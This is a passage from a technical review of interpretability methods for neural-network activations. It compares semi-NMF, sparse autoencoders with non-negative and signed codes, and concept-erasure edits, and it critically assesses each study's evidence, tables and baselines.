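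Semi-NMF ranked first on DINOv2, but its reconstruction accounted for only 57 percent of the variation in the activations, compared with 89 percent for the TopK SAE. It also scored below the original neurons on another measure, which compared the top images with CLIP.

The first two measures use only the most strongly activating images, so they give PCA and DUNE the one-sided reading described above. The prediction score uses all the images and includes negative activations. DUNE came first on this score for DINOv2 and second for the other model, so its good results don't depend on ignoring negative activations. By these measures, a dense, signed code can be about as readable as a sparse, non-negative one. More units alone don't explain DUNE's scores, because dividing each neuron's weights at random gave much worse scores than DUNE's grouping.

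### Stable directions and denser codes

SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often learn different dictionaries. Thomas Fel and others introduced archetypal SAEs in 2025 to address this. An archetypal SAE keeps each dictionary direction close to a weighted average of data vectors, much as convex-NMF does, which limits how much dictionaries can differ between runs.

Bağcı and colleagues measured how reproducible dictionaries are on DINOv2 by matching the directions from separate runs and averaging their similarity, where 100 means identical. The plain SAE scored 13, semi-NMF 77, the TopK SAE 81 and the archetypal SAE 87. All four have non-negative codes, so non-negativity alone doesn't make a dictionary reproducible.

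The archetypal SAE also beat the TopK SAE on all three readability measures for both image models. The two had the same sign constraint and dictionary size, but the TopK SAE used 20 latents for each activation vector, while Bağcı and colleagues set the archetypal SAE to use 10 percent of its latents, which would be about 600. Since the archetypal SAE scored better with a much less sparse code, the restriction on its dictionary is a more likely explanation than sparsity.

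Bağcı and colleagues also tried DUNE on two small language models, where the results depended on the cutoff for counting a feature as active. One test measures whether a feature's description predicts the texts on which it is active. With the usual cutoff of 1 percent of the feature's maximum activation, some SAEs outperformed DUNE on Gemma 3 270M. When Bağcı and colleagues raised the cutoff to 25 percent, DUNE scored higher than every other method in the comparison. A low cutoff works well for codes that are mostly zero, but with a dense code it treats many weak responses as if they were meaningful.

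### Removing a concept with negative values

With a non-negative code, setting a coefficient to zero should remove whatever it added. Bağcı and colleagues tested this on an image-captioning model. They looked for the units that most supported a "yes" to a question such as "Is there a cake in the image?" They then changed those units and checked whether the caption still mentioned a cake and how many of the other objects remained in it.

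One of the SAEs, BatchTopK, is a version of TopK in which the number of active latents can vary between inputs in a batch. Setting all its supporting latents to zero removed the target from only 11 percent of the captions. Doing the same with DUNE's subunits removed the target from 69 percent, but also removed more of the other objects from the captions.

The SAE did better when Bağcı and colleagues set a smaller group of latents to the negative of their maximum activation. This removed the target from 47 percent of the captions and kept 64 percent of the other objects. An SAE's encoder normally can't produce negative values, but its decoder can still use them. Other latents may have still represented the concept after the selected ones were off, and subtracting the selected directions could cancel what remained.

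## Semi-NMF of language-model MLP activations, 2025 to 2026

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) usually combine a non-negative code, a sparse code and a large dictionary. The method that Shafran and colleagues posted in June 2025 and presented at the ACL conference in July 2026 keeps only the non-negative code. It applies semi-NMF to MLP activations with as few as 100 directions and does not limit how many a token may use. Its better steering results are not clear evidence that a non-negative code is useful without a sparse code or a large dictionary, because almost every entry in its dictionary is zero, which is not true of SAEs.

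### Features as small groups of neurons

The method first runs a text through the model and records the activations of all the neurons in one MLP block as a matrix A, with one column per token. Semi-NMF then approximates A as ZY. Each column of Z is a pattern of neurons that tend to be active together, and Y gives the non-negative amount of each pattern in each token.

Each pattern corresponds to a direction in the residual stream. If zⱼ is the pattern's entry for neuron j, and vⱼ is that neuron's output vector, the direction is

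f = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + z₃v₃ + …

This is the vector the MLP block would add to the residual stream if its neurons had exactly that pattern of activations. The features of an SAE trained on the residual stream are not linked to particular neurons in this way.

Shafran and colleagues keep only the 1 percent of entries with the largest absolute values in each column of Z, except for GPT-2 Small, where they keep 5 percent. Each feature therefore uses about 143 of the 14,336 neurons in a Llama 3.1 8B MLP block, or about 154 of the 3,072 in a GPT-2 Small block. They tried dictionaries of 100, 200, 300 and 400 features, always far fewer than the number of neurons.

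Sparsity therefore applies to the features rather than the code, the reverse of an SAE. This choice can matter a lot, as in Hoyer's experiments with faces, where a sparse dictionary produced parts of faces and a sparse code produced whole faces.

### The updates and their starting values

The algorithm repeats Ding and colleagues' two semi-NMF updates, with a sparsity step between them:

1. With Y fixed, set Z ← AYᵀ(YYᵀ + λI)⁻¹. The small number λ keeps the matrix inverse stable.
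2. In each column of Z, set all but the largest 1 percent of entries to zero.
3. With Z fixed, apply the multiplicative update, with its square root, to Y.

They also rescale Y and Z without changing their product. Step 2 can increase the reconstruction error, so Ding and colleagues' proof that the error never rises does not cover the whole procedure.

The main text and the appendix disagree on the starting values of Z and Y, and the main text is probably mistaken. It starts the entries of Z as random numbers between 0 and 1 and draws those of Y from a normal distribution with mean zero, so about half the coefficients in Y would start out negative. Step 3 multiplies by factors that are never negative, so it could not make those coefficients positive, and it might require the square root of a negative number. The appendix swaps the two distributions, which keeps Y non-negative. Suslik, Shafran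 and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, use the appendix version, with every coefficient in Y strictly positive at the start.

### What the sparse dictionary changes

In ordinary semi-NMF, the sign constraint rules out very little, because every coefficient can be raised above zero and one extra direction added to cancel the shift. A sparse dictionary can need more than one. Suppose there are four neurons, each feature may use only two of them, and the features are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). If both have some negative coefficients, cancelling both shifts with a single direction would take something like (−1, −1, −1, −1), which uses too many neurons. The dictionary would need two extra features, (−1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1, −1). With 100 features of 143 neurons each, a single direction that cancelled the shift in all of them could involve nearly every neuron in a Llama block.

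So the sign constraint has more effect here than in plain semi-NMF. But the dictionary's sparsity rule alone prevents most mixing of features that use different neurons. Adding or subtracting the two features in the example gives directions with four active neurons, which the rule excludes whether or not the code is signed. Readable features could therefore come from the sparse dictionary, the non-negative code or both.

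### Detecting concepts

Shafran and colleagues built their main dataset from 20 concepts sampled from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes labelled SAE features. They had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, write ten sentences for each concept, 200 in all. To label a feature, they gave the same model the tokens with the largest coefficients in Y and the surrounding words, and asked for the most obvious connection. In layer 0 of Llama, for example, one feature picked out the word "resonate" and its variants. A feature in layer 23 picked out passages about historical records, such as stone carvings and forgotten texts.

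For each label, GPT-4o-mini then wrote five new sentences that express the concept and five neutral ones. The score compares the feature with the model's activations on these sentences:

1. For each token, calculate the cosine similarity between the feature and the activation vector.
2. Take the highest value in each sentence.
3. Average these values over the five concept sentences, and separately over the five neutral ones.
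4. Take the logarithm of the first average divided by the second.

If the averages are 0.3 and 0.1, their ratio is 3, and the natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1. A feature scores zero if it responds equally to both kinds of sentence.

More than 75 percent of the semi-NMF features scored above zero across the models and layers. They generally scored as well as or better than public SAEs trained on the MLP block's output. In Llama, the average score ranged from 2.99 in the first layer to 0.48 in the last. Shafran and colleagues suggest that the first layer is easier because attention has mixed less context into each token there. Larger dictionaries usually scored higher, but in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, scores fell as the number of features grew.

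The cosine similarity in step 1 can be negative, and the test never computes a non-negative code for the new sentences. The test therefore measures the quality of the directions, regardless of how the method found them. The sign constraint can affect the score only through the directions it produces and the labels, which come from the largest coefficients.

The ratio also depends on how much a feature overlaps with activations in general. Averages of 0.25 and 0.20 give a score of 0.22, while 0.06 and 0.01 give 1.79, even though the difference is 0.05 in both cases. A direction that uses 1 percent of the neurons may overlap little with activations on neutral text, which would raise its score. The public SAEs were also at a disadvantage because their labels came from Neuronpedia, and Wu and colleagues had found that published labels were a major weakness of SAEs in detection tests.

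### Autoencoders of the same size

The public SAEs differ from the semi-NMF dictionaries in size, training data and the activations they reconstruct. For a closer comparison, Shafran and colleagues trained SAEs with 100 latents on the same MLP activations from the same sentences. Semi-NMF detected concepts better than these SAEs did.

Non-negativity cannot explain this result, because the matched SAEs also have non-negative codes. Dictionary size cannot explain it either. The remaining differences are that the SAEs have sparse codes and dense dictionaries, while semi-NMF has dense codes and sparse dictionaries, and that an SAE must compute its codes with an encoder.

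The SAEs also trained badly. Shafran and colleagues tried TopK encoders and a penalty on the sum of the coefficients, each with three levels of sparsity and three learning rates. They trained 252 SAEs across 14 combinations of model and layer and evaluated ten checkpoints of each. Weak sparsity settings gave dense features, and strong ones left many latents permanently inactive. In Gemma, the checkpoints chosen partly by sparsity had so many inactive latents that the researchers dropped this criterion and used only the effect of the reconstruction on the model's predictions.

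They acknowledge that small SAEs could probably do better with more tuning. Two hundred sentences may also be too little data for an encoder that has to work on new text. Semi-NMF has no encoder and fits the coefficients of each training token directly. The comparison therefore favours semi-NMF for very small datasets, but gives little evidence about how well SAEs work at their usual scale.

### Steering in both directions

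In the steering test, the model continues the words "I think that" while the researchers amplify one feature. They set the strength by its effect on the model's next-token probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities do not change. Seven target values, two signs and eight samples for each combination give

7 · 2 · 8 = 112

completions per feature. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly the completions expressed the labelled concept and how fluent they were. The combined score follows AxBench, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, but leaves out the rating for following instructions because these models had no instruction training.

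The comparison covered 100 features per layer from each of semi-NMF, the matched SAEs and the public SAEs. It also included difference in means, calculated for each concept from 72 sentences about it and 72 neutral ones. Semi-NMF beat both kinds of SAE in every layer tested, and often equalled or beat difference in means. Shafran and colleagues suggest that difference in means picks up unrelated concepts because it averages whole sentences, especially in early layers, where tokens carry little context.

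In Llama, the average score for semi-NMF was 0.10 in the first layer, rose to 0.45 in layer 23 and fell to 0.31 in the last. In most of these layers the standard deviation was close to the average or above it, so some features steered well and many hardly at all. The low score in the first layer came from poor fluency, because a change there passes through the entire network.

For later layers, a language model labelled each feature from the tokens whose scores the feature raises or lowers most when passed through the studied model's output layer. Adding the feature late in the network promotes many of the same tokens, so the label and the resulting text agree partly because of how the label was made. This applied to every method, so it gives semi-NMF no obvious advantage.

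Shafran and colleagues tried each feature and its opposite, because some features suppress their concept, and kept the sign that worked better. This is a sensible way to measure whether a direction has any causal effect, but it removes one possible advantage of a non-negative code, that the code fixes which end of a direction is meaningful. PCA and ICA directions have arbitrary signs, but they would do just as well under this procedure if they lay along the same lines as the semi-NMF features.

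### Varying the sparsity and the starting point

Two experiments on Llama varied parts of the method while leaving the sign constraint in place. One kept 1, 5 or 10 percent of the neurons in each feature. The other replaced random starting values with ones from k-means or from the SVD. Averaging the published results over the six layers used for detection and the five used for steering gives:

| Neurons kept | Starting values | Detection | Steering |
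|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | random | 1.70 | 0.29 |
| 1% | SVD | 1.69 | 0.27 |
| 1% | k-means | 1.65 | 0.29 |
| 5% | random | 1.60 | 0.25 |
| 10% | random | 1.61 | 0.22 |

Shafran and colleagues conclude that 1 percent is best for both steering and detection. The steering results support this. The gaps in individual layers are often small compared with the variation between features, but 1 percent scored highest in all five layers. For detection, however, 10 percent did better than 1 percent in four of the six layers, and the higher average at 1 percent comes mainly from the first layer and layer 18.

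All these codes are non-negative, so the decline in steering comes from the dictionary's sparsity. There was no version with a dense dictionary, which would have shown how semi-NMF steers without sparsity.

The starting values mattered mainly for speed. On average, the algorithm needed about 1,480 rounds when started from k-means, 2,470 from the SVD and 3,330 from random numbers. The three versions scored similarly but may have found different features, since two different dictionaries can be equally good at detecting and steering. The k-means averages were not scored before the semi-NMF updates, so it is unclear how much the updates add. That baseline would have been useful because the 200 sentences came in 20 groups of ten, which suits clustering.

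### Neurons shared by the days of the week

The entries of Z show which neurons make up each feature, so one can check whether related features share neurons. Shafran and colleagues checked features for the seven days of the week, learned from 200 generated sentences about dates and units of time. All seven features shared a core set of neurons, and each also had neurons of its own. Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with the other five days. The day features shared few neurons with randomly chosen features.

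They then amplified these groups in GPT-2 Large, again after the words "I think that". The next table gives the change in the logit for each day's name, which is the model's raw score for that token before conversion to a probability. The first row is for the shared neurons, and the other rows are for neurons that belong to only one of the seven features.

| Neurons amplified | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
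|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| Tuesday only | −3.3 | 0.5 | −2.2 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −3.2 | −2.8 |
| Thursday only | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 | 4.5 | −0.1 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| Sunday only | −0.4 | −1.7 | −1.6 | −2.0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 2.6 |

The shared neurons raised the logits of all seven days by similar amounts. Each day's exclusive neurons raised that day's logit. They lowered the logits of the other days in 40 of 42 cases. The two exceptions involved neighbouring days, with Thursday's neurons slightly raising Wednesday's logit and Saturday's raising Sunday's.

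Shafran and colleagues describe this as additive composition, in which the model starts with a general group of neurons for days and adds more specific ones. The activations do combine by addition, but their effects on the output involve a lot of subtraction. If the groups' effects add up, the shared neurons and Tuesday's own neurons together raise Tuesday by 6.2 and Friday, the runner-up, by 3.6. Tuesday's own neurons contribute only 0.5 of the 6.2. Tuesday comes out ahead mainly because its own neurons cancel most of what the shared group gave to the other days.

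Lee and Seung's constraint was meant to prevent this kind of cancellation. Semi-NMF can't prevent it, because neither the features nor the neurons' output vectors have to be non-negative. A positive coefficient means that the pattern is present in the activations, but doesn't imply that it only adds to the output.

### Parents and children

Shafran and colleagues looked for broader groupings by applying semi-NMF again to the features. They factorized the dictionary Z into a smaller dictionary and another set of coefficients, and repeated this with 400, 200, 100 and 50 features. In GPT-2 Small, features for single days merged into features for the weekend or the middle of the week, and then into a general "day of week" feature.

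With non-negative coefficients, each narrow feature in such a tree is approximately a sum of broader ones. Signed coefficients would also allow subtraction, so "Monday" could be "day of week" minus "weekend". Excluding subtraction makes a tree easier to draw, but it does not show that the model organizes its concepts this way. After the factorizations, Shafran and colleagues adjusted all the levels together by gradient descent. Gradient descent alone does not keep coefficients non-negative, and they mention no step that does.

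SAE researchers had observed the reverse process, in which one feature of a small SAE splits into several narrower features in a larger one. Shafran and colleagues argue that this splitting may reflect how the model combines neurons rather than being a by-product of SAE training.

They tested the hierarchy on a larger scale with 873 generated sentences about everyday objects and their components, such as cars and tyres. Two rounds of semi-NMF gave 500 narrow features and 200 broad ones. A narrow feature counted as the child of a broad one if it supplied at least 2.5 percent of it, over twelve times an equal share. For each parent with two or more children, the test had three steps:

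1. Amplify each child separately and note the ten tokens whose logits rise most.
2. Amplify the parent and note its top 50 tokens.
3. Calculate the share of the children's tokens that are also in the parent's list. This is the coverage.

| Model | Parents tested | Coverage by true parents | Coverage with random pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 67 | 0.37 | 0.00 |

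The children of one parent shared almost no top tokens, and coverage was about the same when averaged over individual children. So a parent usually promoted some tokens from several different children. Shafran and colleagues call this strong evidence that the hierarchy belongs to the model's activations and is not an artefact of semi-NMF.

The random pairing is too weak a control for that conclusion. In the second factorization, step 1 of the algorithm makes each broad feature a weighted sum of narrow ones, which the sparsity step and later adjustments then change somewhat. Amplifying a sum should promote many of the tokens that its terms promote, even if the terms are as unrelated as tyres and violins, where the sum would probably promote words for both. A better control would combine unrelated features in the same proportions and measure how well the result covers them. The neurons shared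 by the day-of-the-week features are better evidence, because those features all come from the same level and none is a sum of the others.

### The missing signed version

None of these experiments tests the same method with a signed code. Such a test would only require replacing the multiplicative update for Y with ordinary least squares, while keeping the 1 percent rule, the number of features and the data the same. If the resulting features detected and steered equally well, the sparse dictionary would explain the method's performance. If they did worse, that would be direct evidence that non-negativity helps.

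PCA and ICA could have served as rougher signed baselines. Shafran and colleagues left them out on the grounds that earlier work by Wu and colleagues and by Cunningham and colleagues had found them worse than SAEs in causal tests. That reason is weak here, partly because the causal tests in those two papers covered PCA but not ICA, which appeared only in Cunningham and colleagues' scoring of feature descriptions. The SAEs in those tests also had far more training data than 200 sentences, so the result might not carry over to a setting in which SAEs barely trained. Liu and Han's more favourable results for ICA came out in 2026, after the original version of the paper.

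Shafran and colleagues argue for non-negativity mostly by analogy. They cite Lee and Seung's finding that the constraint encourages a decomposition into parts, and add that semi-NMF keeps this benefit while allowing features with negative entries. But Lee and Seung's argument also depends on a non-negative dictionary. Hoyer's face experiments are a closer precedent, since a sparse dictionary produced parts there.

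A model wrote the training sentences, labels and test sentences and also rated the examples, so the evaluation may have favoured features that match concepts as that model describes them. As a partial check, people rated 50 of the same examples, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.8 with the model's. Clean sentences that each illustrate one concept are also easier to decompose than ordinary text.

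### Erasing concepts from a model

Suslik and colleagues tested the method on ordinary text, using it to try to remove a model's knowledge of a subject, such as Harry Potter or the Second World War, by editing the model's weights. For each of 18 subjects, they took 300 sentences from Wikipedia pages about it and 300 from Wikipedia at large. They then ran semi-NMF on the MLP activations of every layer, with 100 features per layer for Gemma 2 2B and 200 for Llama 3.1 8B. As before, each feature kept 1 percent of the neurons.

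To find features that belong to the subject, they kept those whose average coefficient on tokens found only in the subject's sentences was more than twice their average on tokens found only in the general sentences. A language model then described each remaining feature from its tokens, without being given the subject, and judged in a separate step whether the description fitted the subject. When the subject was Harry Potter, one feature that passed had "Ministry", "Sorting", "Chamber" and "owls" among its top tokens. A feature for the word "that" failed.

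This selection found many more features from the tokens that activate them than from the tokens they promote. In Llama, it found an average of about 90 features per subject from activating tokens and about 11 from promoted tokens. A feature that responds to a subject therefore often promotes tokens with no recognizable connection to that subject, at least when one reads its effect directly through the output layer.

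The edit removes the chosen directions from the MLP weights that read from the residual stream and from those that write to it. Suslik and colleagues compared it with two existing fine-tuning methods, RMU, which pushes the model's internal representations of the subject toward random vectors, and CRISP, which suppresses SAE latents that are active on the subject. They also developed EMBER, which edits the embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens at the model's input. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of correct answers for Gemma, then for Llama. The questions about the subject and about similar topics have four options, so guessing gives 25 percent.

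| Edit | Erased subject (lower is better) | Similar topics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 / 84.4 | 89.2 / 92.4 | 54.2 / 65.0 |
| Semi-NMF | 43.7 / 43.8 | 69.9 / 75.1 | 48.4 / 58.7 |
| CRISP | 32.9 / 36.9 | 70.9 / 76.6 | 52.6 / 59.3 |
| RMU | 43.4 / 22.8 | 72.4 / 78.0 | 50.3 / 62.2 |
| EMBER | 49.4 / 45.8 | 86.4 / 85.4 | 53.7 / 63.6 |
| Semi-NMF and EMBER | 37.7 / 29.1 | 77.8 / 76.4 | 51.0 / 60.4 |

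Removing the semi-NMF features eliminated much of the model's knowledge of the subject, so the features matter causally. On both models, however, CRISP, which uses SAE latents, erased more and did less damage. Semi-NMF had beaten SAEs in the steering results, but the two comparisons do not directly conflict, because the SAEs here were large public ones and CRISP fine-tunes the model, while the semi-NMF edit projects out directions.

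The semi-NMF edit was harder to reverse when Suslik and colleagues tried to restore the lost knowledge by fine-tuning on a few paragraphs about the subject. With semi-NMF and EMBER, accuracy rose by only 6 points on either model, to 35 percent on Llama. It rose to 70 percent after RMU alone and 76 percent after CRISP alone, and adding EMBER lowered these to 47 and 52 percent. Suslik and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of edit, suggesting that finding and removing specific directions is more robust than removing knowledge by fine-tuning. If so, the result is not evidence that semi-NMF features are better than SAE latents. They also tested PISCES, which edits MLP weights directly using SAE features, but left it out of the main comparison because it mainly suppresses what the model writes and did poorly on multiple-choice questions.

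### A signed code for the embeddings

The group used a signed code for EMBER, which factorizes the embeddings of the tokens in the two sets of sentences, again with 100 directions for Gemma and 200 for Llama. Here the sparsity applies to the code. For each direction, the algorithm keeps the 1 percent of coefficients with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. It computes both factors by least squares, so its update for Y is the one a signed version of the MLP method would need.

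EMBER's features passed the same kind of labelling as the semi-NMF features, and editing only those features reduced Llama's accuracy on the erased subjects from 84.4 to 45.8 percent. Adding random noise of the same size to the same embeddings reduced it only to 76.9 percent, so the drop depended on the directions edited. EMBER also harmed knowledge of similar topics much less than the semi-NMF edit did.

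A signed code can therefore produce features that are recognizable and causally relevant. Comparing EMBER with the MLP method doesn't isolate the effect of allowing negative coefficients, because the two methods factorize different data and make different factors sparse. Embeddings may also be easier to decompose, because each belongs to a single token. EMBER also makes little use of the signs, since it takes the absolute values of the coefficients when selecting features, so a token with a coefficient of −2 counts as much as one with 2.

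### Larger dictionaries and regions

Shafran and colleagues name scale as a main limitation. They tested fewer than 500 features in their benchmarks and say that thousands would require further engineering. They also suggest replacing the multiplicative updates with projected gradient descent, which takes ordinary gradient steps and resets negative coefficients to zero. It worked about as well as the multiplicative updates in early trials.

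One obstacle is memory, because semi-NMF stores a coefficient for every feature and token in the data, while an SAE stores only its weights and can process the tokens in batches. In their study of image models, Bağcı and colleagues used projected gradient descent with 6,144 directions and 400,000 activation vectors. The coefficients alone, about 2.5 billion of them, take up roughly 10 gigabytes at four bytes each.

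In their survey, Barez and colleagues judge that semi-NMF features are competitive with SAE features in small evaluations, but that systematic large-scale comparisons are few. Shafran and Geva co-wrote the survey, so this is partly their own assessment. The survey also lists uniqueness guarantees among the strengths of NMF, but these do not apply to semi-NMF, whose dictionary may have negative entries.

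Members of the same group have since proposed a different way to reach larger scales. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) use a mixture of factor analyzers, which divides activation space into regions and describes each activation by the centre of a region and its displacement from that centre along a few local directions. They report that this often steers Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B better than SAEs do. The choice of region resembles k-means, and the displacement within it resembles PCA. In a standard factor analyzer, the coordinates along the local directions can be positive or negative, so the method no longer builds an activation only by adding features.

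## Sparse autoencoders with signed codes, 2025 to 2026

The most direct way to test the non-negativity constraint is to allow negative coefficients while keeping an SAE's sparse code and large dictionary. Three research groups published such SAEs between October 2025 and May 2026. They disagree about whether a signed code improves reconstruction, and only one systematically checked whether the two signs of a latent have related meanings.

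### One latent or two

Suppose a direction s in a model's activations stands for sentiment. A glowing review has the coefficient 3 on s, a complaint has −2 and a recipe has 0. A non-negative code can describe the same texts with two latents, one for s and one for −s:

| Text | Signed code on s | Non-negative code on s and −s |
|---|---|---|
| Glowing review | 3 | 3 and 0 |
| Complaint | −2 | 0 and 2 |
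| Recipe | 0 | 0 and 0 |

This way of rewriting a signed code by doubling the dictionary is known as sign splitting. For a signed code y over m directions, put the positive coefficients in y⁺ and the sizes of the negative ones in y⁻. Then

Zy = Zy⁺ + (−Z)y⁻

Both codes have the same number of nonzero coefficients and the same sum of absolute values, so the usual sparsity penalties don't favour either.

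A non-negative SAE with 2m latents can represent everything that a signed SAE with m latents can by arranging its latents in opposite pairs, and it can represent more because it doesn't have to pair them. At equal width, the signed SAE has the advantage because its coefficients can also be negative. It may therefore beat a non-negative SAE of the same width only because its dictionary is effectively larger. Ruling this out requires comparing it with a non-negative SAE of twice the width.

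A signed code saves more latents when more features have opposites. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) calculate the saving for N features, of which a fraction p come in exactly opposite pairs. A non-negative SAE needs N latents and a signed one needs N(1 − p/2). If every feature has an opposite, the signed SAE needs half as many latents. If one feature in ten does, it needs 5 percent fewer. The signed code doesn't reduce the labelling work, because a reader still has to find out what each end of a direction means.

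### Keeping the largest absolute values

*AbsTopK* argues that sign splitting uses up latents and makes features harder to interpret. Word-vector arithmetic such as "king" − "man" + "woman" ≈ "queen" suggests that some contrasts lie along a single direction. A non-negative SAE either gives "male" and "female" separate latents or loses one side of the contrast. The paper offers this as one reason difference in means, which contrasts examples with and without a concept, often steers better than SAEs.

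The proposed encoder keeps the k values with the largest absolute value, with their signs, and sets the rest to zero. It comes from the same one-step derivation as the standard encoders, but without requiring the values to be non-negative.

The experiments compared AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on two layers each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Each SAE had 16 times as many latents as its layer had dimensions. For TopK and AbsTopK, k was about a tenth of the number of dimensions, from 51 for Pythia to 256 for Qwen. AbsTopK reconstructed the activations more accurately at most levels of sparsity.

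The team also ran six tests from SAEBench. Two of them, sparse probing and targeted perturbation (which removes one concept's latents), are the tests that Liu and Han used for ICA. The other four are:

- Unlearning sets latents related to hazardous biology to negative values and checks whether the model loses that knowledge but keeps its general knowledge.
- Absorption checks for latents with gaps, like Dorrell's "dog" latent.
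- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse profession with gender, and checks whether removing gender latents corrects it.
- RAVEL changes one fact about an entity, such as the country of Paris, and checks whether its other attributes stay the same.

Averaging the published scores over the eight layers gives the following table, where higher is better:

| Test | AbsTopK | TopK | JumpReLU | Layers where AbsTopK was best |
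|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 6 |
| Absorption | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 8 |
| Targeted perturbation | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 8 |
| RAVEL | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Sparse probing | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 6 |

AbsTopK came first in 40 of the 48 comparisons. Its lead was small on most tests and largest on spurious correlation removal and targeted perturbation, both of which set latents to zero.

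Sign splitting could produce part of that lead. If gender takes up one signed latent but two non-negative ones, zeroing a single latent removes the whole contrast from the signed SAE but only half of it from the non-negative one. A fair comparison would give the non-negative SAE twice as many latents and zero twice as many, but the study included no non-negative SAE of double width. A 2026 audit also questioned the reliability of both tests, and Wieciech and colleagues left them out of their own evaluation for that reason.

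The team used steering to try to make Qwen and Gemma handle harmful requests more safely. The average score on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, rose from 18.0 without steering to 75.6 with AbsTopK, 73.8 with TopK, 74.2 with JumpReLU and 75.9 with difference in means. The average score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 1.1 points with AbsTopK and by 2.8 with each of the non-negative SAEs. Researchers can set the latents of any SAE to negative values by hand, so the difference, if real, must come from the directions the SAEs learned.

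None of these tests measures whether a person can understand the latents. The team decided against automated interpretability scoring because earlier work had cast doubt on it. The only evidence of interpretability is one latent that was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in pairs of otherwise identical sentences. This example shows that a signed latent can represent a recognizable contrast, but not how often signed latents do so or what else activates this one.

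### Better on synthetic data, worse on real activations

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, adopted signed codes while working on a different problem, which is that SAEs tend to learn different dictionaries in different training runs. They call an SAE identifiable if independent runs find nearly the same directions and codes, apart from the order and sign of the directions. The mathematical guarantees they wanted to use require that no two directions lie close to the same line. A dictionary containing both d and −d violates this, so they replaced TopK with AbsTopK.

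They trained both kinds of SAE with the same recipe, on activations from Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2. The activations had 768 dimensions, and each SAE had 4,096 latents, with 40 active at a time. They also made 768-dimensional synthetic data from 4,096 random directions. Each cell in the table lists the TopK result first, then AbsTopK. The last two columns compare separate training runs, and 1 means perfect agreement.

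| Data | Reconstruction error | Similarity of dictionaries | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.447 / 0.318 | 0.61 / 0.94 | 0.11 / 0.49 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.166 / 0.177 | 0.81 / 0.87 | 0.40 / 0.63 |
| DINOv2 | 0.217 / 0.235 | 0.84 / 0.86 | 0.52 / 0.52 |

The synthetic coefficients could have either sign, so TopK would have needed 8,192 latents to represent the data fully. AbsTopK had a large advantage on these data, as expected from sign splitting. On real activations, however, the signed code's error was 7 to 8 percent higher, when it should have been lower if those activations also consisted mostly of two-sided features. The higher error contradicts the results in *AbsTopK*. Nelson and colleagues suggest that differences in training may explain the disagreement.

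The higher error must come from the encoder or the training, because for a fixed dictionary the best signed code with 40 active latents is always at least as accurate as the best non-negative one. One plausible explanation is that a one-sided latent is easier to keep off. Suppose a latent's encoder value, before the bias, is 2 when its concept is present, 0.8 on loosely related texts and 0 on everything else. A bias of −0.8 changes these values to 1.2, 0 and −0.8. With TopK, the latent is then off on everything except its concept. With AbsTopK, −0.8 may be one of the 40 largest absolute values, so the latent can become active on texts unrelated to its concept.

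The researchers also gave the signed SAE an encoder that refines the code over five steps and a penalty that pushes directions used together toward being perpendicular. Consistent with the explanation above, the error fell to 0.148 on Pythia and 0.191 on DINOv2, below TopK's. The comparison had no TopK SAE with the same encoder, so it doesn't show which sign rule is better when both have a good encoder. The five-step version's dictionaries were also less stable on real activations.

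Signed codes made the dictionaries more reproducible. This matters for interpretation because two runs that find different features can't both have found the model's own features. But a reproducible dictionary can still be hard to interpret, and no one labeled the latents in the study.

On the SAEBench tests for Pythia-160M, TopK scored higher than AbsTopK on spurious correlation removal (0.381 to 0.330) and targeted perturbation (0.043 to 0.031), and marginally higher on sparse probing. *AbsTopK* had reported the opposite order on smaller and larger models. Nelson and colleagues note that zeroing latents may favour TopK, because in a non-negative code zero clearly means that a concept is absent. Sign splitting may favour AbsTopK on the same test, so neither set of scores is good evidence about the sign constraint. This comparison also had no non-negative SAE of twice the width.

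### A gate that opens on both sides

The sign-aware SAE by Wieciech and colleagues builds on the gated SAE, in which a gate determines whether a latent is active and a separate calculation determines how strongly. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate, so it doesn't shrink the coefficients of active latents.

The new version lets the gate open in either direction. For a latent with direction d and a decoder bias b, it first computes

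t = d · (x − b) and π = αt + β

where α and β are learned numbers. The activation function, called Bi-Jump-ReLU, then has three cases:

- If π > δ⁺, the coefficient is ReLU(g⁺t + c).
- If π < −δ⁻, the coefficient is −ReLU(−g⁻t + c).
- Otherwise, the coefficient is 0.

The thresholds δ⁺ and δ⁻ set a dead zone in which the latent is off, g⁺ and g⁻ scale the two sides, and c is a shared offset. With α, both scales and both thresholds set to 1, and β and c set to 0, the values 3, −2 and 0.5 become 3, −2 and 0. The gate has its own bias β, which can also make a latent one-sided by shifting one threshold beyond the values the gate receives. Because β doesn't enter the coefficient, this avoids the difficulty that an AbsTopK encoder has with a large negative bias. The team found the separate scales unnecessary and recommends one scale and one threshold for both sides.

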